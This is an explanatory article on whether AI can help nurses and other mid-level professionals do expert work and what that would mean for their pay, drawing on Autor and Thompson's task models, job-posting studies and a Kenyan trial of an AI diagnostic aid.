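# The New Middle Class Thesis: Can AI Let Nurses and Other Mid-Level Professionals Do Expert Work?

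## What the thesis claims and the ideas it rests on

The new middle class thesis holds that artificial intelligence (AI) can make expert knowledge available at low cost, so that people with substantial but shorter training can do work now reserved for elite professions. The usual example is a nurse. Suppose a patient comes to a rural clinic with a fever and a pain in the side, and the nearest doctor is two hours away. The nurse takes a history, examines the patient and enters the findings into a diagnostic program. The program returns a ranked list of likely causes and suggests a blood test to distinguish between the top two. The nurse orders the test, settles on a diagnosis, prescribes a drug and takes responsibility for the result. Without the program and a law that lets nurses do these things, the patient would have had to wait for the doctor.

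That picture can mean two things. The upgrading claim is that AI lets mid-level workers such as nurses, paralegals and tutors make decisions that only elite experts make now. The remainder claim is that AI takes over the cognitive part of a job and people keep the relational part, which is the work whose value depends on one person attending to, knowing or answering to another. For example, a program might make the diagnosis while the nurse explains it, calms the patient and notices that the patient doesn't plan to take the pills.

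Writers often confuse the two claims, since the same clinic using the same program could fit either one. But the claims may have opposite implications for pay. A nurse who makes decisions that few people are qualified to make has a scarce skill. If the program makes the decisions, the clinic needs somebody kind and reliable, and many more people fit that description. *Expertise*, a 2025 paper by the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) economists David Autor and Neil Thompson, found that past automation raised wages and cut employment in occupations where it eliminated the simpler tasks, and lowered wages and raised employment where it eliminated the expert ones.

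The label therefore covers several related arguments. In some, AI leads to better pay for nurses, and in some it leads to cheaper care for patients. A health system could achieve either without the other. The fullest statement is Autor's essay *AI Could Actually Help Rebuild The Middle Class*, which Noema magazine published in February 2024. It makes the upgrading claim, and most later discussion starts from it.

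### Tasks, expertise and permission

Economists who study automation treat a job as a set of separate tasks. *Beyond Job Displacement* (Autor and Thompson, December 2025) points out that a radiologist reads X-rays but also consults with patients, coordinates with other doctors, manages staff and writes up findings. Software that reads the X-rays removes only one of these tasks. Often one worker has to do several tasks together because splitting them between people or machines costs too much, which economists call task bundling. For example, whoever explains a scan to a patient needs to know what is on it.

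A routine task, such as adding up an invoice, follows explicit rules from start to finish. Non-routine tasks do not, and they range from choosing a treatment for a cancer patient to cleaning a hotel room where the guests have left their things about. Much non-routine work draws on tacit knowledge, which people have but cannot put into words, as the philosopher Michael Polanyi observed in 1966. For example, nearly anyone can recognize an adult's face in a baby photograph, but nobody can write down the rules for doing it. This limited what computers could do for decades, because a programmer had to spell out every step in advance. Modern AI systems instead learn such patterns from examples, and the whole thesis depends on this ability.

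Expertise is the knowledge or skill that a task requires. It brings higher pay only when the task needs it and few people have it. Autor compares two jobs that both consist of preventing collisions. In 2022 the median American air traffic controller earned $132,250 and the median crossing guard $33,380. Lives depend on both, but controllers train for years, while most states require no formal training for crossing guards. A controller could therefore fill in for a crossing guard, but not the other way around. Whether a task is expert work also depends on the occupation. Autor and Thompson note that proofreading is inexpert work for a professor and expert work for an editorial assistant.

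A worker who knows how to do a task may still not be legally allowed to do it. A license is legal permission to practice an occupation, which the state grants only to people who meet set training and examination requirements. A nursing graduate who has not yet passed the licensing examination may know as much as a new nurse but cannot legally work as one. Scope of practice is the list of acts that the holder of a given license may perform. Nurse practitioners (NPs), who are registered nurses with a graduate degree, can prescribe without a doctor's supervision in some US states but not in others, even when their training is the same.

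### The argument of 2024

Autor describes the history of work as a succession of kinds of expertise. Before the Industrial Revolution, the valuable kind was artisanal. A blacksmith filed and fitted every part of a musket by hand, so its parts would not fit another musket he had made from the same design. The craft required knowing the procedure and having the judgment to adapt it to each piece. Mass production broke such crafts into simple steps, and early factories hired mostly children and unmarried women to do them at very low pay. Skilled weavers lost their livelihoods, and about five decades passed before working-class living standards began to rise.

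As machines grew more complicated, factories and offices needed people who could run them. Machinists, typists, bookkeepers and telephone operators had what Autor calls mass expertise. They mastered tools and exacting rules, and often had to read and calculate, which a growing share of Americans learned in high school. The work helped build a new middle class but left little room for discretion. In 1911, the management theorist Frederick Winslow Taylor described a workplace where managers planned each man's tasks at least a day ahead and usually gave him complete written instructions.

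Programmers can write instructions for work of that sort. Computers took over more and more routine tasks, and clerical, administrative and production jobs disappeared. Professionals gained from the same change because, on Autor's account, information is only an input to decisions. Once computers had made information easy to get, doctors, lawyers and engineers spent less time gathering it and more time deciding, and their earnings rose steeply. They have what he calls elite expertise, which is procedural knowledge and judgment learned over years of supervised practice and applied to one-off cases where mistakes have serious consequences. Workers who would once have become typists or machine operators moved into food service, cleaning, security and personal care, which already paid little and now had more people competing for each job. In a lecture the same year, Autor (2024) described the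 result between 1980 and 2015 as a barbell, with jobs growing at the two ends of the pay scale and shrinking in the middle.

The Harvard economist Lawrence Katz (2025), in *Beyond the Race between Education and Technology*, finds that US wage inequality rose from 1980 to around 2015 and has narrowed modestly since, though it remains historically high. This updates Autor's account of a four-decade rise. Katz also points to causes besides computers. The supply of educated workers grew more slowly after 1980 than before, and trade, immigration, unions and minimum wages all affect pay. If computers were only one cause of the middle class's decline, a technology that reversed their effect would not fully restore the middle class.

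Computers made information easy to get, which raised the value of the people who could judge it. Autor argues that AI could work the other way, supplementing judgment so that more workers could make high-stakes decisions. He has in mind AI used as decision support, software that advises a worker who still makes the decision and answers for it. He expects better jobs for workers without college degrees and smaller gaps in earnings. He also expects cheaper services. He cites an estimate by two Federal Reserve economists that over four decades US health care prices rose by around 200 percent relative to household incomes, and education prices by around 600 percent.

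These hopes partly conflict. In this account, services become cheaper because expert labor becomes less scarce, but scarcity also keeps expert pay high. A nurse who takes on diagnosis gains only while the number of people able to do the same stays limited. As evidence, Autor cites early experiments in which AI tools sped up programming, writing and customer service, and the precedent of NPs, who won the right to diagnose and prescribe despite resistance from organized medicine. But NPs hold master's degrees, earned a median of $125,900 in 2022 and are, in his own words, "elite decision-makers." Their rise moved work from the most highly trained profession to one not far below it, which is quite different from creating better jobs for people who never went to college.

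### What the argument takes for granted

Autor calls his thesis "not a forecast but a claim about what is attainable." He makes it depend on training and on institutions.

Autor uses the example of replacing a fuse box to argue that people need training to use expert guidance safely. Dozens of online videos show how to do it. But if he had never held a pair of electrical pliers and found partway through that the fuse box in his nineteenth-century house differed from the one in the video, he would risk a shock or a fire. A trained electrician could use the same video well, because an electrician knows how to handle high voltage and what to do when the job differs from the video. Autor applies this reasoning to medicine. With guidance from AI, an experienced medical worker might master an unfamiliar type of catheter. An untrained adult might also manage until something went wrong. The thesis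 therefore offers little to people with no grounding in the field, and it leaves open how much grounding is enough.

However, a video is a poor stand-in for AI because it shows one fuse box, while an AI system can work from a photograph of the user's own fuse box and answer questions about it. Autor comes close to conceding this in a later paper, *Building pro-worker artificial intelligence* (Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson, 2026). It describes a hypothetical tool that uses helmet-mounted cameras and sensors to guide uncertified technicians through aircraft maintenance. The technicians would need basic mechanical ability and a willingness to follow directions, and their pay would fall accordingly. How much foundational training a job requires therefore depends partly on how good the tool is and what its makers designed it to do. A better tool could let more people do the work but also lower their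 pay.

Autor uses nuclear fission to illustrate how institutions shape the use of a technology. North Korea has nuclear weapons but no civilian nuclear power plants, while Japan has dozens of plants and no weapons, although the physics is the same. Similarly, a hospital could buy diagnostic software to let its nurses treat more patients or to employ fewer nurses, and laws, payment rules and the buyer's interests will determine which it does. The thesis is therefore hard to refute, because a bad outcome would count as a bad choice rather than a failed prediction, but its separate assumptions are easier to test.

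### How Autor put the case in 2025 and 2026

Later versions of the thesis cover who loses in much more detail. Autor and Thompson write that doctors' wages may fall as their monopoly on diagnosis erodes, while nurse practitioners and physician assistants could earn more if the law lets them take on the work. They imagine nurses using AI tools to provide sophisticated diagnosis in rural areas that cannot attract specialists, and they compare the change to what Uber did to taxis. That comparison is less encouraging than it sounds, because Acemoglu and colleagues report that while American taxi and chauffeur employment grew greatly between 2000 and 2018, drivers' average earnings fell from 67 to 55 percent of the economy-wide average.

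In the same paper, Acemoglu and colleagues call the upgrading idea "expertise-leveling" and illustrate it with the pulse oximeter, which measures the oxygen level in a patient's blood. Before it existed, one worker drew blood, another analyzed it and a doctor or nurse interpreted the result. Now a medical technician takes the reading alone. The technician's work becomes more valuable, but the other workers' skills become less scarce unless they can move on to harder cases. For this reason, Acemoglu and colleagues don't call such technology unambiguously good for workers, a description they reserve for technology that creates new tasks. The economist Joshua Gans complained in *wtf is pro worker ai* that the paper never makes clear what "pro-worker" means. The new middle class thesis doesn't need the term, but its supporters have to accept that some of nurses' gains may come out of doctors'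 earnings, which gives doctors a reason to resist.

Autor has also extended the idea to nurses' aides and X-ray technicians. In January 2026 he told Sara Frueh, in *How Is AI Shaping the Future of Work?*, that better tools could let them do more skilled work, as well as nurses and NPs. He proposed a "moonshot" to redesign how the US delivers some of its health care and what each occupation is allowed to do, arguing that at least half of the money spent on health care is public. Asked how hopeful he was, he said that only some of what is possible is likely.

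It is unclear how long the arrangement would last. Acemoglu and colleagues expect AI to do better as a collaborator than as a replacement, because a tool must be nearly flawless to work alone but not to advise. This reasoning weakens as the tools become more reliable. Autor and Thompson recall that in chess, teams of a human and a machine briefly beat both humans and machines playing alone, until human help no longer improved the machines' play. They think customer service may be going the same way. In 2024 Autor cited the slow progress of self-driving cars as a reason to doubt that machines would soon do hands-on work unaided, but two years later Acemoglu and colleagues described driverless taxis spreading across American cities.

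Autor's most recent evidence bears on training. Lichtenberg (2026), in *The economist behind the 'China shock' says AI is a paradoxical 'skill-disequalizer'*, reports on a trial that Google ran and funded and that Autor wrote up with six Google employees. The trial enrolled 133 patent lawyers at 11 US firms and randomly gave two-thirds of them an AI drafting assistant. Graders who did not know which lawyers had used AI scored the drafts. After 90 days, access to the tool had raised scores by 0.38 standard deviations, roughly enough to lift a median draft above 65% of unassisted ones if scores follow a bell curve. The researchers then took the tool away and tested the lawyers' own judgment. Lawyers with seven or more years in practice had improved on average but junior lawyers had not, and Autor called AI "a performance equalizer, but a skill-disequalizer."

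The junior lawyers were already qualified professionals, so people may need more than a credential to learn from such a tool. The scores with the tool matter more to the upgrading claim from day to day, since a nurse would normally have the software at hand, but the scores without it matter when someone has to notice that the software is wrong.

### The links in the argument

For AI to give the nurse in the rural clinic a doctor's work, and better pay for doing it, several things have to hold together:

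1. Mid-level workers must make better decisions with AI than without it, and good enough ones to stand in for the expert. That includes catching the program's mistakes.
2. Relational work must stay with people, and somebody must value it enough to pay for it. The remainder claim rests almost wholly on this. Autor's theory of pay gives grounds for doubt: as he told Frueh, daycare teachers and school bus drivers carry great responsibility for low wages, because most adults can learn the work fairly quickly.
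3. The law must let mid-level workers act on what they and the software conclude. Autor and Thompson expect medical guilds to try to prevent it.
4. Enough people must have the foundational training. A reply to the Frueh interview, Issues in Science and Technology's *The AI Expertise Paradox*, warns that as routine knowledge work erodes, so may the practice through which people have always built their judgment.
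5. The gain must reach the workers. It could go instead to patients and insurers as lower prices, to employers as profit or to software companies as fees. Patients might be much better off in that case, with nurses' pay where it was before.

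## How automating part of a job changes its pay

Autor and Thompson compare two office jobs to show that pay depends on which tasks automation removes. In 1980, American inventory clerks earned slightly more than accounting clerks. Both jobs were full of routine tasks. Accounting clerks recorded transactions and reconciled bank statements, while inventory clerks kept stock records and worked out prices. Over the next four decades, computers took over much of this work in both jobs, with opposite results.

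| | Accounting clerks | Inventory clerks |
|---|---|---|
| Hourly pay in constant dollars, 1980 and 2018 | $13.07 and $18.17 (up 39%) | $14.30 and $12.43 (down 13%) |
| Number employed, 1980 and 2018 | 1.62 million and 1.11 million (down 32%) | 0.54 million and 1.48 million (up 175%) |

The difference lay in the work that computers left behind. Accounting clerks still had to solve problems and make decisions that required specialized knowledge, so fewer people could do what remained of the job. Inventory clerks mostly had to count, stock and weigh things, which more people could do. Online shopping also created a great deal of warehouse work, which probably explains part of the growth in the number of inventory clerks. But extra demand alone would normally have raised their pay. Falling pay alongside rising employment suggests that more people had become able to do the job.

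The usual economic models of automation don't explain why the two kinds of clerk fared so differently. In those models, automation mainly reduces the demand for labor, though higher productivity may make up some of the loss (Autor, MIT course slides, 2026). Autor asks in the slides whether exposure to automation can be good for workers, and the experience of the accounting clerks who kept their jobs suggests that it can.

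### How the model works

Autor and Thompson rank all expert tasks on a single scale from 0 to 1. A worker with expertise *e* can do a task of difficulty *t* only if

*e* ≥ *t*

Below the scale are generic tasks, such as greeting customers or packing light boxes, which nearly any adult can do.

In the model, an occupation consists of expert tasks up to some hardest task, *h*, plus a number of generic ones. A worker has to do every task that a machine doesn't, and someone who can do all but one of them produces nothing. The hardest remaining task therefore determines who can enter the occupation. Expertise beyond that level adds nothing to output, so a brain surgeon would be no better at packing boxes than anyone else.

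Machines can do every expert task up to a level *m*, which rises over time. Their share of the work in an occupation is

*a* = min(*h*, *m*) / [*h* + *g*(1 − *h*)]

where *g* sets how many generic tasks jobs contain. Suppose *h* is 0.8 and *g* is 1.5, so that the job has 0.8 units of expert tasks and 0.3 units of generic ones. When *m* reaches 0.4, machines do 0.4/1.1, or 36 percent, of the work, and the job still requires expertise of 0.8. When *m* reaches 0.8, machines do 73 percent of the work and only generic tasks remain. Anybody can now take the job.

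With *L* workers and *K* machines, the occupation produces

output = *C* × *L*^(1 − *a*) × *K*^*a*

where *C* depends on *a* and on how good the machines are. Buyers can switch between the things that different occupations produce, and λ measures how readily they do so. When supply equals demand in every market, pay in the occupation is

*w* = [(*Y*/*L*) × (1 − *a*) × (η/*r*)^(*a*(λ − 1))]^(1/(λ − *a*(λ − 1)))

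Here *Y* is the output of the whole economy, η is how much a machine can do compared with a worker, and *r* is the cost of renting a machine. Automation affects pay in three ways. It leaves people a smaller part of the job, 1 − *a*, which lowers pay. Where machines are cheap and capable, so that η/*r* is high, it makes each worker more productive, which raises pay. Earlier models included these first two effects. Autor and Thompson add a third, which is that automating the last of a job's expert tasks lets in people who couldn't do the job before. This increases *L* and lowers pay.

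If machines are productive enough, pay rises as *m* increases towards *h*, because people in the job get more done and nobody new can enter. When *m* reaches *h*, pay immediately drops to the level of unskilled work and employment in the job jumps. Steady technical progress can therefore benefit a group of experts for years and then eliminate their advantage. Total output rises throughout, though some people are always made worse off.

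In this version of the model, machines can do easy tasks before hard ones. AI doesn't always follow that order, since software can read a scan but can't turn a patient over in bed. Autor and Thompson note that their general model allows machines to take over tasks in any order. If a machine takes over only a job's hardest task, the entry requirement falls to the expertise needed for the next hardest.

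The effect on pay can also reverse over time, depending on the order in which tasks are automated. In *Beyond Job Displacement*, Autor and Thompson give the example of Amazon's warehouses, where inventory software took over much of the thinking. An undercover worker reported in 2013 that "we don't think for ourselves." Amazon now plans to replace more than half a million warehouse jobs with robots, which would take over the physical work. The remaining jobs could be more technical, better paid and much scarcer.

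### Testing it on 303 occupations

To test the model, Autor and Thompson needed to measure how much expertise a task takes. They used the words in government job descriptions. Specialists have words that other people rarely meet. For example, "luminance" is almost a thousand times less common than "color" in the school and college texts that served as their guide. But rarity isn't enough. "Pernicious" is rare too, yet it turns up in writing on all sorts of subjects, while "elasticity" usually means that somebody is discussing economics. A word therefore scores as expert if it is both rare and concentrated in a few subjects. The formula is

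expertise of a word = 100 − 10 × (log₁₀ *U* + 4)

where *U* is how often the word appears per million words, adjusted for how evenly it spreads across subjects. They averaged the scores of the words in each task and then of the tasks in each job.

This measure doesn't require anyone to judge which jobs are skilled, but it produces some odd results. "Mop" counted as a fairly expert word until Autor and Thompson corrected such cases with a list of 3,000 words that most fourth graders know. Dental assistants score well above computer scientists, who earn more than twice as much.

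They then compared task lists from 1977 and 2018 for 303 occupations that cover nearly all US civilian employment. An AI model turned each task description into a set of coordinates, so that descriptions with similar meanings lay close together even if the wording had changed. They counted a 1977 task as removed if it had no close match in 2018, and a 2018 task as added if it had no close match in 1977. File clerks, for example, lost the task of entering data with a keypunch and gained the task of entering it into a computer.

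Between 1980 and 2018, a rise of one standard deviation in the expertise a job required went with an 18 percent rise in pay. A rise of a tenth of a standard deviation went with a 5 percent fall in employment. When a job gained 10 percent more tasks of unchanged difficulty, pay rose by about 3 percent and employment by 14 percent. One would expect this pattern if adding tasks increases the demand for workers and requiring more expertise reduces the supply.

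These relationships are statistically reliable, but changes in expertise alone account for less than 4 percent of the variation in pay growth between occupations. In the average job, expertise rose by less than a hundredth of a standard deviation per decade. Clerical work had the largest rise of the twelve broad occupational groups, about 0.03 standard deviations per decade. At the estimated rate, that would have raised clerical pay by only about 2 percent over the whole period. Either the accounting clerks' 39 percent raise had other important causes, or the word measure misses much of what changed in their work.

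A correlation also can't show that automation caused the changes in pay. To test this more closely, Autor and Thompson looked at routine tasks, which made up half of all tasks in 1977 but two-thirds of those that later disappeared. They calculated how each job's expertise would have changed if it had lost all its routine tasks. Relative to other jobs, pay later fell in those predicted to lose expertise and rose in those predicted to gain it. The results for employment were weaker, with no significant effect until they dropped four occupations that had shrunk dramatically, including telephone operators and textile machine operators. Those jobs broke the model's assumption that some tasks always remain for people, and more jobs could do the same as AI improves.

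Autor and Thompson also could not tell how much of the fall in average pay came from lower pay for people already in a job and how much came from lower-paid newcomers. That difference matters to a nurse deciding whether to welcome a new tool. The study's data leave out physician assistants and teacher's aides, because those titles lacked a match in one of the two sources. In both jobs, somebody with shorter training works beside a fully qualified professional, which is the situation the thesis describes.

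### A doctor, two kinds of nurse and a care aide

Suppose a doctor has expertise of 0.9, a nurse practitioner 0.8, a registered nurse 0.6 and a care aide, who washes, dresses and feeds patients, 0.2. These numbers are invented, but their order is enough to show what the model implies. Diagnosing difficult cases without AI requires 0.9. If the law lets everyone do the work they can do, pay should change roughly as follows.

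| What the AI does | Doctor | Nurse practitioner | Registered nurse | Care aide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writes notes and fills in forms | Rises | Rises | Rises | Little change |
| Lets nurse practitioners diagnose difficult cases | Falls | Rises | Little change | Little change |
| Lets registered nurses diagnose them too | Falls further | Loses some or all of the gain | Rises | Little change |
| Does all diagnosis and assessment, leaving only bedside care | Falls | Falls | Falls toward the aide's pay | Uncertain |

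The upgrading claim corresponds to the two middle rows. The registered nurse's pay rises only if the tool lowers diagnosis to about 0.6 and not much further. Better software therefore helps the registered nurse only until aides can use it, and the nurse practitioner only until registered nurses can.

The remainder claim corresponds to the last row, where aides can do what is left of the registered nurse's job. Nurses' pay would fall less if some of the bedside work were difficult. For example, telling a family that treatment has failed is relational work that few people can do well without practice.

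The model leaves out licensing laws. In practice, a rule that only registered nurses may do certain bedside tasks would protect their pay from competition by aides for as long as the rule lasted. But similar rules stop nurses from taking on diagnosis.

The historical data offer some support for upgrading. Autor and Thompson estimated the effects of added and removed tasks separately, and found that pay rose in jobs that gained tasks harder than their average. For a nurse's pay to rise in the same way, the new task has to remain hard once the nurse has the tool. If a program makes the diagnosis and the nurse only reads it out, the job has gained an easy task, and pay in jobs that gained easy tasks fell relative to others.

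Hosseini and Lichtinger (2026), in *Generative AI and Occupational Entry Barriers*, extend the model to tools that make a task easier while a person goes on doing it. They describe a race between productivity, which raises pay, and scarcity, which falls as more people qualify. Their formula for a small change comes to approximately

change in pay = [(σ − 1) × time saved − newcomers] / (σ + ε)

where "time saved" is a fraction of working time and "newcomers" is the number of newly qualified people who join, as a fraction of those already in the job. σ plays the same part as λ above, and ε measures how strongly the number of workers responds to pay. Suppose a diagnostic tool saves doctors 20 percent of their time and brings in newcomers equal to 30 percent of their number, with ε at 1. If σ is 2, pay for the work falls by about 3 percent. If σ is 4, the value that Autor and Thompson use in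 their illustrations, it rises by 6 percent. A nurse who moves into the work could gain in either case, because doctors' pay starts so much higher.

### Demand, skills and the edges of a job

That example shows how much the effect on pay depends on demand. Autor and Thompson assume that λ, the elasticity of demand, is greater than one, which rules out cases where higher productivity by itself makes an occupation's work less valuable. The elasticity is the percentage by which the quantity bought rises when the price falls by one percent. Suppose AI cuts both the price of a clinic visit and the staff time it takes by 20 percent. With an elasticity of 2, visits rise by about 40 percent and the clinic needs 12 percent more staff time. With an elasticity of 0.5, visits rise by about 10 percent and the clinic needs 12 percent less staff time. Nurses' pay could then fall even if nobody new entered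 the job.

Autor and Thompson acknowledge that something like this could explain the decline in accounting clerks, who may have become so productive that businesses soon had all the bookkeeping they wanted. In health care, the thesis looks strongest in places that experts don't serve, such as a rural area with no doctor nearby, because demand is probably more elastic where people now go without a diagnosis than in a city with plenty of doctors.

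The single scale of expertise is also unrealistic, because it implies that a doctor can do everything a nurse can, and plenty of doctors would struggle to run a ward overnight. Freund and Mann (2025), in *Job Transformation, Specialization, and the Labor Market Effects of AI*, instead model each worker as having separate skills for different tasks, and they find that automation then has large and very uneven effects on earnings. If a program took over spotting what is wrong with patients, a nurse who is excellent at that but awkward with patients would lose an advantage, while a nurse with the opposite strengths might gain.

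Hosseini and Lichtinger relax the assumption in another way. They had a language model estimate how long people in each occupation would need to retrain for every other one. Moving from nursing to medicine takes much less retraining than moving from nursing to law, even though doctors and lawyers may need similar amounts of expertise overall. When they simulated AI shortening these times, pay gaps between occupations narrowed by about 9 percent in the long run, with four-fifths of the change coming within nine years. That is modest compared with the goal of rebuilding the middle class, and it leaves out AI's effect on productivity, which widens the gaps in their other simulations.

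The model also assumes that automation can remove tasks from a job, but that employers can't divide the remaining tasks among different workers. Garicano, Li and Wu (2026), in *Weak Bundle, Strong Bundle*, examine what happens when they can. In an occupation with a weak bundle, separating the tasks costs little. AI does one task by itself, a person does the rest, and the job becomes narrower. If demand for the product is inelastic enough, workers lose out. In an occupation with a strong bundle, handing over one task spoils the others. AI then helps the worker do the whole job better, and the worker keeps a share of the revenue.

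If patients can type their symptoms into a tablet and get a reliable diagnosis, a clinic can separate diagnosis from the rest of nursing, which favors the remainder claim. But if the diagnosis depends on what the nurse notices and the patient admits during the examination, the tasks belong together, and AI is more likely to make the nurse better at all of them.

Notes on a talk, published by Princeton, list three things that can hold a strong bundle together. The tasks may have to be coordinated, one task may produce knowledge that another needs, or their results may be measurable only together. For example, if a patient gets worse, it may be impossible to tell whether the diagnosis was wrong or the nurse explained the treatment badly, so it helps to make one person responsible for both. The notes use radiology as their main example. The AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton warned in 2016 that software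 would displace radiologists, but radiology is still among the best-paid medical specialties and is hiring at record levels. Reading scans is only part of radiologists' work, and they also decide the hard cases.

In *May Your Job Be Messy*, Coy describes a three-tier scheme that puts nurses in the middle tier with store and factory managers. These jobs mix thinking that AI can do well with physical, social and relational work that people still do better. For now, the scheme places most of them below the point where AI could work alone. This is encouraging for nurses, but a strong bundle, in which tasks are hard to separate, protects whoever holds it, and in diagnosis that is often the doctor.

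*Endogenous Task Bundling, Skills and Automation* models this problem. In its model, pay follows the most expert task in a job, and protecting a bundle of tasks can preserve the top job while eliminating the less expert role that used to do the automated task. For example, if a hospital requires a doctor to oversee every part of a diagnosis, AI might do the preliminary assessment that a nurse used to do and pass it straight to the doctor. Mid-level workers can do better in the model if running the machine requires knowledge of the particular case. Their jobs can then take on more tasks, as with a nurse who has followed a patient for months and knows what to tell the program. The job is more likely to split if the machine has a standard interface that needs no such knowledge.

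### Evidence since ChatGPT

Bouke Klein Teeselink and Daniel Carey ran the most direct test so far of the expertise theory on AI. They analyzed hundreds of millions of job postings in 39 countries from before and after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. According to King's College London's *Study identifies key elements which determine impact of AI on jobs* (2026), postings fell by 6.1 percent on average in occupations where AI could do many of the tasks. The fall was larger in countries with strict employment protection, perhaps because firms hesitated to hire people they might be unable to dismiss later.

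Pay changes broadly fit the theory. Pay rose in jobs where AI could do the less skilled tasks, such as a human resources specialist's paperwork. The university reports that it fell where AI could do the expert tasks, as with junior software engineers. But Hosseini and Lichtinger describe the same study as finding only that advertised pay did not rise in those jobs, and *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* (Steele and Cruz, 2026) calls the increase in the first group of jobs slight. So there is better evidence that AI raises pay by removing easy tasks than that it lowers pay by removing hard ones. Neither result shows what happens when AI lets one occupation take over another's expert tasks, which the upgrading claim depends on.

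The evidence on employment so far fits the theory less well. Autor and Thompson expected AI to lower junior programmers' pay while perhaps increasing their number, as people with fewer technical skills entered the field. Several studies that Hosseini and Lichtinger cite have instead found that employment and hiring fell among young workers in the occupations most exposed to AI. The cause is disputed. Steele and Cruz cite research that attributes the decline to remote work, which makes junior staff more expensive to train. But making a job easier doesn't necessarily bring in more workers, since employers may have AI do it instead.

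Steele and Cruz compared seven measures of how exposed occupations are to AI. In the measures published since 2020, better-paid jobs tend to be more exposed. When they averaged five of the measures, jobs in health care practice offered the best combination of high pay and low exposure.

Hosseini and Lichtinger simulated how exposure to AI would affect pay, using language-model ratings of 19,265 tasks in 923 US occupations. In the simulation, pay at the top rose sharply because AI saved highly expert workers a lot of time and few other people came close to qualifying for their jobs. Workers in upper-middle occupations also became more productive, but their skills became less scarce. Pay at the bottom rose modestly as workers left for better jobs. Overall, inequality between occupations increased. The projections come from a simple model that holds the list of tasks in the economy fixed, but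 they show that AI could lower barriers to skilled work and still widen pay gaps.

In *What Jobs Can AI Learn?*, Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink (2026) study what AI could learn next. They had language models rate how well 17,951 tasks in 894 US occupations suit reinforcement learning, the source of much recent progress in AI. In this method, an AI system attempts a task many times and gets a reward for good results. It works best when a computer can simulate the task and check the outcome. Any task that requires a body scored zero. On a scale from 0 to 100, mid-level positions scored highest, at 42.9, compared with 37.0 for entry-level positions and 34.2 for executives. By pay, the average score rose from 34.2 in the lowest tenth of positions to 42.7 in the eighth tenth, then fell to 39.0 in the top tenth.

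These differences are not large, and once the researchers accounted for seniority they found no clear link between pay and learnability. "Mid-level" here also refers to a position's rank, so it includes a lawyer halfway up a firm as well as a nurse. Still, the finding raises doubts about whether AI will spare mid-level workers, because the index measures how easily AI could learn to do a task alone, and the upgrading claim depends on those workers staying involved.

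A low score wouldn't guarantee a nurse's pay either. About 44 percent of all the tasks scored zero because they require a body, and nurses do a lot of hands-on work. But aides can do some of that work too. A nursing job could have a low average score even as AI became able to do the tasks that make it pay more than an aide's.

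## What happens when mid-level health workers use AI to diagnose

Nurses can earn more by taking on diagnosis only if AI helps them diagnose well. Researchers have tested whether it does in Kenya and Nigeria, where health workers with less training than doctors often treat patients on their own. Sub-Saharan Africa has about 0.3 physicians per 1,000 people, compared with an average of 3.9 in the mostly rich countries of the OECD. In Kenya, clinical officers fill much of the gap. They have a three-year diploma, and they diagnose patients and prescribe drugs, often with nobody more senior to ask.

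### A trial with 103 clinical officers

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomized trial at 16 clinics in and around Nairobi run by Penda Health, a private network. The researchers randomly gave 52 clinical officers an AI tool and had 51 work as usual. These officers saw 9,691 patients in the trial between April and July 2025.

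The tool, AI Consult, ran inside the software where officers kept their notes. As an officer filled in the record, OpenAI's model GPT-4o checked it in the background and returned a green signal for no problem, yellow for a minor one or red for a critical one. The officer could accept the advice, adapt it or ignore it. Running the model cost about four cents per patient.

Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) describes how the tool helped Vyonne Njeri, a clinical officer in Nairobi, catch a heart defect in a four-month-old boy. He had a fever and a stuffy nose, and Njeri thought he had a cold. The tool displayed a yellow alert about his raised heart rate and suggested checking his heart. Njeri heard a whoosh through a stethoscope and referred him to a specialist, who confirmed the defect. "That's something I would have missed on any other day,"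 Njeri said.

Six Kenyan family doctors reviewed the records of 2,000 visits in the trial and rated the diagnosis, the completeness of the notes and the treatment plan. Officers with the tool had about 1.7 times the odds of a better rating on each.

The trial's main measure, however, was treatment failure within 14 days. Treatment counted as a failure if the patient came back with the same symptoms, needed emergency or higher-level care, or suffered a safety problem such as a missed diagnosis. It failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2 percent) whose officers had the tool and for 94 of 4,654 (2.0 percent) whose officers did not.

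### Why the adjusted result points the other way

Although the raw failure rate was slightly higher with AI, the trial's main statistical estimate leans in AI's favor. That estimate is an odds ratio, which divides the odds of failure with AI by the odds without it. The odds are the number of failures divided by the number of successes, so the raw counts give

(102 / 4,591) / (94 / 4,560) ≈ 1.08

A ratio above 1 means treatment failed more often with AI. But after Agweyu and colleagues adjusted for differences between clinics and between officers, the ratio was 0.77, so the odds of failure were 23 percent lower with AI.

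The most likely explanation is that the two groups of officers worked in different places. At a clinic called Pipeline, officers with the tool saw 90 of the trial's patients and officers without it saw 585. At Zimmerman, officers with the tool saw 1,088 and those without it saw 401. If treatment fails more often at clinics like Zimmerman for reasons unrelated to the tool, such as sicker patients, the raw totals make AI look worse than it is. The following invented numbers show how this can happen.

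| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic with sicker patients | 90 failures in 3,000 (3.0%) | 40 failures in 1,000 (4.0%) |
| Clinic with healthier patients | 8 failures in 1,000 (0.8%) | 30 failures in 3,000 (1.0%) |
| Both clinics | 98 failures in 4,000 (2.45%) | 70 failures in 4,000 (1.75%) |

AI does better at each clinic but worse overall, a pattern known as Simpson's paradox. Each officer also saw about 90 patients on average, so a few officers with many failures could change the result of such a close comparison.

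The adjusted figure is therefore the fairer one, but it is imprecise. Its 95 percent confidence interval runs from 0.55 to 1.08, so the data fit anything from a large reduction in failures to a small increase. Agweyu and colleagues also estimate that AI did better at 14 of the 16 clinics. That count overstates the consistency across clinics, because the trial had fewer than 200 failures in all, or about 12 per clinic, and their method pulls the estimate for a clinic with little data toward the overall average.

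The researchers had planned a trial large enough to detect a fall in failures from 2 percent to 1 percent. One of them, Bilal Mateen, told Michigan Public that detecting a meaningful difference would take about 139,000 people. The results make a large short-term benefit unlikely, but a modest one of perhaps five fewer failures per 1,000 patients is still possible.

### Better notes and unchanged treatment

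The notes improved, but the results were not clearly better. One reason is that treatment failure is too rare to reveal small gains. Another may be that officers could copy the AI's suggestions into the record, so the record could improve more than the care did.

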